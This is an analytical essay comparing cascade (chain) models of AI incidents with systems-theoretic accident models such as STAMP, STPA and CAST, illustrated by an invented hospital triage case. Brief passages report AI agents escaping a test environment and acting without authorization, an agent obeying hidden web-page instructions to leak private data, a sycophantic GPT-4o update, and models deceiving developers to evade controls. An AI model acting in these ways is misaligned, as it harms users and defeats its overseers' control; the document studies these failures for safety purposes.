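# Do AI Incidents Cascade from Model Flaws to Institutions? Testing Chain and Systems Models Against the Record

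## What does it mean to say that an AI incident cascades?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm, such as a car under automated control hitting a cyclist or police arresting the wrong person after a faulty face-recognition match. Some accounts of AI risk describe such incidents with a cascade model, in which each stage of harm causes the next. The harm starts with a flaw in an AI model, the trained program that turns inputs into scores, text or actions. It then spreads to the people who rely on the output, to the organizations they work for, and finally to courts, markets and public services. The cascade model is appealing because it reduces a complicated event to a single sequence, in which fixing the first problem would prevent everything after it.

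A rival account comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that explains accidents by how parts interact. On this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, and it may have no single starting point. The best-known theory of this kind is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

Writers on AI also use "cascade" more loosely. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses the word for interactions between components, which tests of single models or finished applications miss. This meaning is closer to the systems view than to a chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to any failure that crosses from one area of governance to another, including a 2022 ransomware attack on a New Delhi hospital that began as a security failure and became a privacy failure. The cascade model itself is narrower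 because it specifies where a failure starts and in which direction it spreads.

### Incidents and the databases that record them

An AI incident database is a public archive of such events, compiled largely from press reports and modeled on record-keeping in aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, explains that the airline industry keeps shared records of both accidents and events that only raised the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. Expert investigators examine both technical and human factors. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to this self-examination.

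The analogy is imperfect because aircraft accidents share one well-defined setting, whereas AI can turn up anywhere, and the AI Incident Database collects published allegations without ruling on each of them. One of its earliest entries grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, when people still disagreed about how much technology and human factors had each contributed. Incident archives have grown a good deal since then. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three of them and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

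Those archives do not all define "incident" the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in databases and statutes and finds that the main difference is whether they require actual harm or also include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard".

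The AI Incident Database includes some near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) illustrates the limits with two robots. An event counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. California's law on the most capable models goes further. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has been harmed.

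The database's editors treat an AI system as "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the sole or main cause, and the term "AI system" can include human operators and office workflows as well as the model. An entry therefore does not establish that a model was at fault. A wrong answer ordinarily does not qualify as an incident if nobody relies on it, so a flaw in a model becomes an incident only once something has happened outside the model. Editors count later lawsuits, recalls and investigations as part of the original incident. To trace harm through stages, researchers must decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether one model's harm across many deployments makes one incident or many. Sidhu and colleagues list both questions among the field's open problems.

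### Four levels and three impact layers

In the cascade model, harm can move between four levels: the AI model, the individual, the organization and the institution. Causes and harms can occur at any level.

The last two levels are easy to confuse because everyday English calls a hospital an institution. An organization is a company or agency that builds, sells or deploys the AI system. An institution is a body or set of rules on which many organizations depend, such as a court system, a regulator, a market or a public service. The economist Douglass North used the word only for rules. *Institutions* (North, 1991) defines them as humanly devised constraints on political, economic and social interaction, whether formal, like constitutions and property rights, or informal, like customs and codes of conduct. The wider sense is more practical for incidents because the reports usually name a court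 or an agency and seldom a rule. Its drawback is that one body can belong to two levels. A court that buys software to predict reoffending acts as an organization when it chooses the software. If the software undermines the fairness of the court's judgments, the harm is to an institution, because everyone else relies on those judgments.

A second scheme, common in the research literature, has three layers instead of four levels. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) as a guide to where safety testers should look. For misinformation, testers at the capability layer measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and whether the application marks its content as synthetic. At the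 systemic impact layer, they look for effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which depend on factors such as whether fact-checkers exist.

Weidinger and colleagues did not intend the layers as a cascade, although they look like one when printed one above the other. They describe the layers as not sequential, with gradual boundaries and influence in both directions. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data affect what a system can do. Allmendinger and colleagues later adapted the scheme to label real events by where the harm first arose, which they call the "impact layer". Under their rules, a wrong output that harms the person it concerns belongs to capability, a working system that someone uses against another person belongs to human interaction, and a harm that exists only in aggregate is systemic.

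| Level | What it covers | Nearest impact layer | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model and its outputs | Capability | A harm can first arise in an output although its causes lie elsewhere |
| Individual | A person who uses the system or is subject to it | Human interaction | A person harmed directly by a wrong output falls under capability |
| Organization | A company or agency that builds, sells or deploys the system | None of its own | Effects on care within a single clinic fall under systemic impact |
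| Institution | A body or set of rules on which many organizations depend | Systemic impact | The layer also takes in the natural environment |

The lack of a layer for organizations is the most awkward gap, because it hides the level at which someone decides to buy, staff and supervise an AI system. In 2018, for example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues assign this to the capability layer, which is correct by their rules because the harm first arose in what the robot did. But that label doesn't explain how the warehouse came to have a pressurized can of irritant within the robot's reach.

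### One hospital, told twice

An invented example illustrates how the two accounts differ. A hospital buys a triage model that scores patients arriving at its emergency department from 1 (can wait) to 10 (needs a doctor now).

One night the model gives a score of 3 to a patient whose tiredness and aching jaw are signs of a heart attack. The triage nurse accepts the score and sends the patient to the waiting room, where the patient collapses two hours later. Over the next months the nurses come to trust the scores, the department drops its own second assessment, and more patients wait too long. Neighboring hospitals that bought the same model have the same problems. When the pattern becomes known, the regulator orders all the hospitals to switch the model off within a week. None has enough staff to return to manual triage, so emergency care slows across the region. In this chain, a wrong score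 first misleads a nurse, then weakens a department, and finally damages a public service.

The early steps are realistic enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) reviews research, including studies of clinical decision support, on automation bias, the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it. People are most likely to skip the check when they are under mental load, as a triage nurse at night usually is. Okumura also sketches a similar four-stage cascade, as a theoretical extension beyond the paper's data.

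The example of that night can be widened to include more of the hospital. The managers bought the model to shorten queues, and they paid for it by removing one of the two triage nurses from the night shift. The vendor had warned that about one urgent patient in fifty would receive a low score, so a nurse should reassess everyone below 4 within twenty minutes. With thirty people waiting, the one nurse on duty could not do this. The nurse could accept a score with one click but had to write a justification to override it. Patients who deteriorated went to another ward, and that ward's records never came back to the emergency department. The managers therefore saw shorter queues and no errors, and they abolished the second assessment at the next budget round.

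In this version the patient still collapsed, but it is hard to identify any part that failed. The model erred about as often as the vendor had stated, the nurse did as much as one nurse could, and the purchase came in under budget.

Both versions include the wrong score and fit the few facts a newspaper would probably print. In the first, the question is why the model gave a 3, while in the second it is why nobody checked the score, when everybody should have expected occasional errors. If the chain fully explains the harm, halving the model's error rate should roughly halve the harm. In the second version, managers might decide that a better model lets them do without the remaining nurse, and much of the gain would be lost.

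The second version also contains a chain, which runs back from the collapse to the score. But that chain continues back to the staffing decision and the purchase, and then to whatever made the managers so anxious about queues. The cascade model adds something substantial to the idea that accidents have causes only because it holds that the incident begins in the AI model and that each level passes harm up to the next.

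### Where the causes lie and how far the harm spreads

The cascade model combines a claim about where the causes of an incident lie with a claim about how far its harm spreads. People easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about both. For example, they cite a bad outcome for a public service as proof that flaws in AI models are dangerous, whether or not such a flaw caused it.

Where an incident's cause lies does not determine how far its harm spreads. Suppose a programming error in the triage model gives the lowest score to anyone over a hundred years old. The first such patient waits an hour too long before a nurse notices the problem and reports it. The cause lies in the model, but only one person is harmed. Now suppose the model has no flaw, but the hospital's managers use it to pick out expensive patients and divert them to the public hospital across town, until emergency care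 there breaks down. The harm reaches an institution even though the cause lies in an organization rather than in the model.

Two November 2024 incidents involving Google show how much the reach of harm can vary. In the first, the harm fell on one person, a student whom Google's Gemini chatbot told to die. In the second, as Allmendinger and colleagues recount, Google's changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. The loss of traffic threatened the outlets' revenue and, with it, press freedom, an institution that depends on them.

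The same study uses separate labels for where the harm arose and who suffered it, and the two do not always match. It linked 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Of these, 169 concerned disinformation or surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, or the concentration of power. The harm arose at the systemic layer in 103 of the 169, but it fell mainly on society as a whole in only 63.

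Harm can spread by reaching more people at the same level or by reaching a different level. A tax chatbot that costs a million people ten dollars each may leave every institution intact, whereas one invented precedent in a legal filing can disrupt a court's proceedings. An institution's response to an incident is also different from harm to the institution. If the patient's family sues the hospital, the court that hears the case is doing its ordinary work, and Atherton and McGregor classify such lawsuits as a response to the incident. Counting them as harm to the court would make almost every injury that leads to a lawsuit look like a cascade.

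Where incidents begin matters for deciding where to spend effort on prevention. If most begin with flaws in models, testing models before release protects everyone further along. If they begin with people misreading sound outputs, training and better interfaces should do more, and if they begin with decisions about purchasing, staffing and supervision, organizations have to change. In October 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6 percent of the safety evaluations its researchers could find for generative AI tested capability, while 9.1 percent tested human interaction and 5.3 percent tested systemic impact. That emphasis on capability is sensible only if the cascade model is right. How far harm spreads matters instead for deciding how much a given kind of prevention is worth and who besides the hospital should have a plan.

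But knowing the cause of an incident does not fully settle how to prevent it. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for checking AI that controls physical equipment, allows for a weakness in one layer of a system to cause visible harm in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and holds that the control usually belongs in a different layer from the one where the harm appears. In the hospital, the harm appeared in the waiting room. A second nurse on the night shift might well have prevented it even with the wrong score, and the hospital could have hired one long before the vendor found a way to recognize every heart attack.

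## What would a chain from model flaw to institution predict?

A second nurse on the night shift might have kept the wrong score from leading to the patient's collapse. That remedy follows the logic of the first chain model of accidents, published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company. Heinrich pictured an industrial accident as a row of five falling dominoes. A worker's ancestry and social environment produce a personal fault, such as forgetfulness, which leads to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, then to the accident, and finally to the injury. Removing any one domino stops the fall, and Heinrich considered the unsafe act or hazard the best one to remove.

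Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, 63,000 of them from plant managers and the rest from insurance records, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. He blamed unsafe acts for 88 percent of accidents. But *Theory of Accident Causes* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, reports that he provided no data for the domino theory itself. Counting cases can show that unsafe acts are common, but not that a personal fault set off the act or that the injury depended on it.

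### Chains that begin in organizations

The textbook chapter *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, from *Behind Human Error*, describes the domino model as a fixed sequence of events set off by a root cause. Later chain models also used a sequence but started it further from the worker.

The psychologist James Reason made the most influential change. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) traced several disasters in high-risk technologies to human failures that occurred long before anyone could have recognized an emergency. Many factors had to coincide, each necessary but none sufficient alone. His "Swiss cheese" model represents each safety barrier as a slice of cheese and its weaknesses as holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors and violations by people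 at the front line, or "sharp end". Others are latent failures, such as poor equipment design or understaffing, which can lie dormant for years.

Latent failures matter more for prevention because one can cause many different errors. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, give an example from radiation treatment for cancer. A gap in training may lead one person to position a patient wrongly and another to mark the wrong anatomy on a scan. Correcting each mistake separately would leave the gap in place. Wong and Pawlicki still class the Swiss cheese model, like the domino model, as a chain-of-event model because both describe a linear path to the accident.

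Reason's model did not specify what the holes were in practice. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) listed them for aviation in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which they developed from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined with data from the US Army, the Air Force and civil aviation authorities. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organizational influences. For example, a budget cut might reduce training and flying time. Supervisors then have to give difficult tasks to pilots who are out of practice, and they may send two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night. The pilots communicate poorly, and one of them makes a fatal error. An investigator starts from that error and works back to the causes that began in the organization.

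The cascade model of AI incidents reverses this order, putting the technical error first and the organization later. The two can be compatible, since HFACS covers the causes of an error and the cascade model covers its effects. For example, an airline's poor training can cause a crash that then ruins the airline. But combining them puts the error in the middle of the chain, while the cascade model requires it to come first.

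### Recent AI versions

Of recent proposals about AI, Okumura's four-layer cascade is the closest to the cascade model. It grew out of an experiment on four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Okumura gave them six sets of business figures, each showing a correlation that did not establish a cause. In one set, firms using AI had cut labor costs by 15 percent on average, but those firms might differ from others in size and industry. Each model received each set ten times with a request for academic scrutiny and ten times with a request for management advice, making 480 trials in all.

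The models identified a specific obstacle to a causal conclusion in 92 to 100 percent of responses to the academic request, but in only 7 to 18 percent of responses to the request for advice. All but one of these cautious responses to requests for advice came from the scenario that asked how to judge the matter. The other was among 200 responses to the five scenarios that asked for a recommendation or for help presenting one. When Okumura followed up by asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73 to 100 percent of the new responses were cautious. One of the four models scored all the responses, but Okumura also scored 50 of them without seeing its scores and agreed with it on 90 percent. The prompts were all in Japanese and all concerned adopting AI at work.

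The cascade starts with this missing caution. First, a recommendation based on a correlation proves wrong. Then the organization acts on a false belief about causes and ends up worse off. Next, errors build up in the work of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) until nobody can trace them. Finally, people excuse decisions by saying "the AI decided", and the organization loses its ability to notice and correct mistakes. Okumura did not follow any organization over time to test this sequence. All four layers concern a single organization, so the cascade does not extend to courts, markets or public services.

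The trials don't quite establish even the first layer. They show that the models left out warnings, but not that the advice was wrong or that anyone followed it. They also make it less clear where the chain starts, because the same models gave the warnings when the request changed. Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution, which would place the cause in the models or with their developers. But a manager who asks only how to sell a plan to the board also contributes to the omission.

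In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) use "cascade" for a web of problems among people who work with AI. They draw on research from fields including healthcare, journalism and defense, and group the problems into six clusters: misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI. Features of the task, the AI system and the people involved can trigger these problems. They may start before the system has produced any output, when an organization divides the work badly between people and AI.

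Some of these paths form loops. Checking a stream of AI outputs is tiring, so people take shortcuts and trust the system too much. As they rely on it, their skills fade and they grow more anxious, and overwhelmed workers may then hand even more work to the AI. Detailed explanations of an AI system's output should help users judge it, but they can feed the same loop by adding to the mental load and making people less likely to check. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of these links remain largely untested.

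Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the operating loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network or governance around it. They present the levels as complementary ways to diagnose one incident, not as steps in a chain. They apply all four to cybersecurity tests in which AI agents reached real systems. The agents found a route out of the test environment, continued past their intended limits, and did things nobody had authorized, while oversight was weak. Under this framework, the weak oversight need not have resulted from the escape and could just as well have made it possible.

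Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the phrase "chain of causes" in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which takes HFACS as one of its models. Their chain ends roughly where the cascade model begins. The cause closest to the incident is what they call a cognitive error by the agent. System factors, such as training data and the software around the model, combine with contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools, to produce that error. For example, an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The agent misunderstood what it should do, but its developers had also failed to filter its inputs, and somebody had planted the instructions.

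Even a developer can have difficulty tracing a problem back to its own choices. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. A database could reasonably record this as a model flaw, even though no single change was necessarily a mistake.

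*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* centers on combinations of this kind and gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee tells the chatbot they feel overwhelmed. The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the supposed crisis, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Different companies may control different parts of the system. Each part can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effects of the others, and some parts form loops, so an investigator may find no single part that started the trouble.

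### Four claims that evidence could refute

The cascade model combines one claim about where incidents begin (origin) with three about how harm spreads (order, transmission and one-way flow). An incident can fit some of these claims but not others.

**Origin.** If incidents follow a chain, the first departure from proper operation occurs in the AI model. Testing this claim requires a rule for what counts as a departure. Pilots who approach a runway over dark, featureless ground often have the illusion that they are higher than they are. In HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann do not count this illusion as an error, because it is well known and pilots learn to rely on their instruments instead. They count the pilot's mistaken response to it. By the same reasoning, a wrong triage score within the vendor's stated error rate is not a departure, but the hospital's failure to reassess patients with low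 scores is. Counting every wrong output as a departure would place many more origins in the model, so researchers need to settle the rule before they read the cases.

If incidents follow a chain, harm passes in order from the AI model to individuals, then organizations, then institutions, without skipping a level. A counterexample would be a person without a lawyer who files a brief citing a precedent invented by a chatbot, if the brief disrupts the court before any organization is harmed.

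A chain model predicts **transmission**, meaning that the harm at each level causes the harm at the next. Harms can occur in the predicted order without one causing the other. Suppose a regional budget cut removes a triage nurse in March and several ambulances in September. A patient is harmed in the spring and the public emergency service in the autumn, but preventing the first harm would not have saved the ambulances. The test implicit in Heinrich's dominoes is whether the later harm would still happen without the earlier one.

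**One-way flow.** In a chain, events at later levels do not affect earlier levels. Wong and Pawlicki describe a loop that would violate this. Frontline staff act unsafely partly because their managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the procedure is flawed partly because staff had not reported earlier problems. The engineer Nancy Leveson built such feedback into her accident theory, STAMP, because she considered chains of failures inadequate for explaining accidents in complex systems.

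| Proposal | Where it starts | Fixed order? | Does each step cause the next? | Feedback to earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS, by Shappell and Wiegmann | Usually in the organization | Yes, toward the operator | Yes | Not part of the scheme |
| Okumura | In the AI model's advice | Yes, within one organization | Yes, in theory | Implied, since the organization gets worse at correcting errors |
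| Ahmed and colleagues | In the task, the AI system or the people | Only in the stages of collaboration | Yes, though largely untested | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | At any of four levels | No | Not necessarily | Possible |
| Ezell and colleagues | In system and contextual factors | Yes, toward the agent's error | Yes | Not part of the scheme |
| *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* | In no fixed place | No | Through interactions | Yes |

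None of these proposals describes harm moving in a fixed sequence from a model flaw to an institution. The full cascade model is therefore a stronger claim than any of them, and evidence against it would not count against most of them. It could still serve as a simplification if a few incidents contained loops. But if most incidents did not start in the AI model, there would be no basis for the cascade model's main practical advice, which is to fix the AI model first.

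### The arithmetic of a chain

Writing the chain as a formula makes its assumptions easier to see. Let M mean that an AI model's output is wrong, U that a user acts on the output, O that the organization's checks let the resulting decision through, and I that the decision goes on to harm an institution. The chance that one output leads all the way to institutional harm is then:

P(M) × P(U|M) × P(O|U) × P(I|O)

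The vertical bar means "given that", so P(U|M) is the chance that a user acts on an output given that it is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four numbers are 0.01, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. Of a million outputs, 10,000 are wrong. Users act on 3,000 of these, the organization fails to catch 600 of those, and 30 harm an institution.

The chain formula assumes that each stage depends only on the one before. Once a user has acted on an output, the reason the user accepted it should make no difference to whether the organization catches the mistake. Without this assumption, the chance of all four events occurring together is still a product, but each factor must take account of everything that came before. The third factor would be P(O|M,U), the chance that the organization misses the error given both the wrong output and the user's action, and the fourth would be P(I|M,U,O). The chain formula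 leaves M out of the third factor and both M and U out of the fourth.

That assumption fails if the same pressure affects both. Suppose the users accepted the wrong outputs because the hospital was short of staff, and the people who review their decisions were equally rushed. The organization normally misses 20 percent of errors, but under this pressure it misses 80 percent. Now 2,400 of the 3,000 errors get through and 120 harm an institution, four times as many as before, although the AI model is no worse.

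Wong and Pawlicki describe the same problem in radiation treatment. A clinic can have a second physicist check each treatment plan, but if the clinic is too busy, both physicists may miss the same critical item. The popular Swiss cheese picture makes this easy to overlook. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes a version in which holes open and close at random and line up by chance, but a staff shortage can open holes in several slices at once. For systems made of several AI agents, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the parts' reliabilities without evidence that they fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A hospital that used a second copy of its triage model to check the first would therefore gain less than if the two copies failed independently.

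The formula can also give the wrong answer even when every average in it is correct. In the next example, one-fifth of outputs come during busy shifts. As before, 1 percent of outputs are wrong, and 5 percent of the errors the organization misses harm an institution.

| Shift | Share of outputs | Users act on a wrong output | Organization misses the error | Institutional harms per million outputs |
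|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80% | 0.15 | 0.05 | About 4 |
| Busy | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 360 |
| All shifts | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 75 |

A hospital that tested its users and reviewers separately, with the same mix of shifts, would measure averages of 0.3 and 0.2 and calculate 30 harms per million outputs. The true figure is 75, including 72 from busy shifts. Halving the model's error rate would reduce the total to about 38. Hiring enough staff to make every shift quiet would reduce it to about 4 with the same model, because the extra staff would improve both the user and reviewer stages.

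The formula covers only harm that begins with a wrong output. If managers use an accurate model to turn away expensive patients, the formula leaves out any damage to public hospitals. The origin claim implies that such cases are rare enough to ignore. The formula also treats outputs one at a time, although many institutions can withstand scattered errors and fail only when errors accumulate. A regional emergency service, for example, doesn't break down once for every 33,000 triage scores. The formula better suits cases like the invented precedent, where a single error may be enough.

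Within those limits, the chain predicts that the number of harms should shrink from level to level, and that halving any one of the four rates should halve the harm to institutions. The first prediction is a weak test, since almost any account would predict fewer damaged institutions than wrong outputs. The second is more informative, but it can't show whether the stages share a cause. They did in the example with busy shifts, and halving the error rate still halved the harm.

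Feedback would make this prediction wrong. Ahmed and colleagues describe a halo effect in which people see an AI system do well at one task and conclude that it is generally competent. Suppose the vendor halves the triage model's error rate to 0.005, and users, now more confident, act on 60 percent of wrong scores instead of 30 percent. If the other two rates stay the same, the result is 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05, which is again 30 institutional harms per million outputs.

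## How do systems-theoretic methods explain an accident?

In that last example, halving the error rate did not help because users came to trust the scores more. Nobody at the hospital tracked how often users accepted a wrong score, so nobody could respond. Systems-theoretic methods explain accidents by identifying gaps in monitoring like this one.

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STAMP, the theory behind systems-theoretic methods. Engineers apply it through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find possible accidents before they happen, and investigators apply it through CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to explain accidents that have happened.

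### Safety as a control problem

Traditional safety engineering tries to keep parts from failing. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) aim instead to keep the whole system within safety constraints, which are conditions it must meet to avoid harm. For example, aircraft in flight must stay a minimum distance apart. No airline can guarantee this alone, and if each chose its own schedule, too many planes might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, so air traffic control enforces the constraint on all airlines.

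A controller is any person, organization or program that enforces a constraint. It issues control actions, such as an instruction to a pilot, and receives feedback, such as the aircraft's position on radar. It also has a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. This may be a person's mental model or a few values stored in a program. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* explains that controllers choose their actions according to their process models, so a competent controller with a wrong model can cause an accident. Poor training can make the model wrong from the start, and missing, late or incorrect feedback can make it wrong later.

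The managers of the hospital with the triage model were in this position. They received feedback on queues but not on the patients who deteriorated on another ward, so abolishing the second assessment was sensible given what they knew.

Controllers usually form a hierarchy. The nurse controls who sees a doctor first, the managers control how many nurses are on duty, and a regulator sets rules for the managers. A control structure is a diagram of these relationships, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. Leveson adds that each controller needs a responsibility, the authority to carry it out, and a way for others to hold it accountable. At the hospital, the vendor knew that low scores needed checking but had no authority over staffing, and the night nurse responsible for checking them didn't have time.

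Leveson and Thomas also give a smaller example of missing feedback, from a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Its pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Fixing the software was therefore a better remedy than the obvious ones, stronger pedals or better-trained pilots.

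### Accidents in which every part works

The Mars Polar Lander needed its engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. The sensors also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 meters above the surface. Leveson and Thomas use the case to show that software can meet its written requirements and still destroy a spacecraft.

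They also describe a day when car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices worked correctly, but the ferries' motion triggered them, which disrupted a public service because nobody could drive the rental cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, was more serious. According to Leveson's analysis, the plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets in its reactors. Operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, producing gas and raising the pressure. The liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare,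 part of the exhaust gas system. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working nearby.

The automatic system and the relief valves worked as designed, but Leveson calls the design itself flawed, partly because the reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots. Someone who prefers chain models could treat the flawed design as the first event. The case is therefore a counterexample only to the idea that an accident must begin with a part departing from its specification.

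That is still a problem for the cascade model of AI incidents, which claims that they originate in such a departure in the AI model. The claim is also harder to test because a trained model may have only a vendor's statement about how often it errs, whereas a relief valve has a rated pressure.

### STPA: finding accidents in advance

STPA has four steps. Analysts begin by deciding which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, leaks of private data or damage to a reputation. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. (The OECD uses "hazard" for an event instead.) For a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, because the plant's designers can control the release but not the wind. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "brake failure" at this point, because other causes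 then become easy to overlook. For the hospital, the hazard might be that an urgent patient waits more than twenty minutes without a nurse's assessment. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint, which is that a nurse must assess every urgent patient within twenty minutes.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, starting with a few controllers and adding detail later. They then examine each control action for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to a regulator's order to stop using the triage model.

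| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | Nurses report missed heart attacks, but the regulator lets hospitals keep using the model |
| The controller takes the action, and this causes a hazard | The regulator orders every hospital to stop, although none has the staff for manual triage |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The order takes effect before the hospitals have hired more nurses |
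| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The regulator lifts the order before the vendor has corrected the model |

An order meant to protect patients can therefore be unsafe. In the chain version of the hospital's story, the regional slowdown in emergency care was the last effect of a wrong score. In a control structure, the regulator's one-week deadline also caused the slowdown, and a slower withdrawal might have prevented it even after the earlier harm.

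The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe action might have no effect. The regulator might have no staffing figures, or might assume that nurses still practiced manual triage. Or it might issue a sound order that some hospitals never carried out. Each scenario suggests a requirement, such as checking staffing levels before setting a deadline.

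The strongest test that Leveson cites comes from a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined it with an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts look for deviations such as a pipe with no flow. The team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve to close, an omission that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, identified the fire's causes. It did not know about the fire and had only information from before the plant opened.

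This is good evidence that STPA can find things a competent HAZOP misses, but it concerns one plant, and the STPA team could ask questions about the system as they arose. Leveson, who created the theory behind STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. *STPA Handbook* makes the stronger claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more.

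### CAST: explaining an accident that has happened

An STPA of the hospital would produce a long list of ways patients could come to harm, but it would not show which of them harmed the patient with the heart attack. Picking the scenarios that seem to match after the outcome is known is prone to hindsight bias. CAST is therefore the right method for explaining incidents that have already happened.

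It has five steps, in much the same order as the chapter on CAST by Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*:

1. Assemble the basic information. Investigators define the system, the loss and the hazard, set out the events leading up to the loss, and examine what happened physically.
2. Model the control structure that was supposed to prevent this kind of loss.
3. Analyze each component of that structure, from the equipment to the regulator, to see how it contributed.
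4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, conflicting responsibilities or a gradual move toward higher risk.
5. Recommend changes and arrange to check that they work.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, investigators should record each component's safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions it took, the context, and the flaws in its process model. The aim is to learn why people's actions made sense to them at the time. A summary on Ecosyste.ms of Leveson's guidance lists "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of hindsight bias.

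This approach explains why the Moerdijk operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms, actions that many reports would simply call human error. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and alarms and pressure swings seemed normal to them during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly because their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

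Leveson then follows the control structure upward. Operators without the necessary experience had written the startup instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Management relied on the operators to stop the process if anything looked strange, but did not give them the information they needed to recognize a problem. Dutch regulators, short of resources, mainly checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether it followed them.

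Leveson could not determine why the control system lacked an emergency stop for startups, because the official accident report gave no reason and she could not ask the designers. An investigator who relies on published reports can show that a control was missing but often has to guess why.

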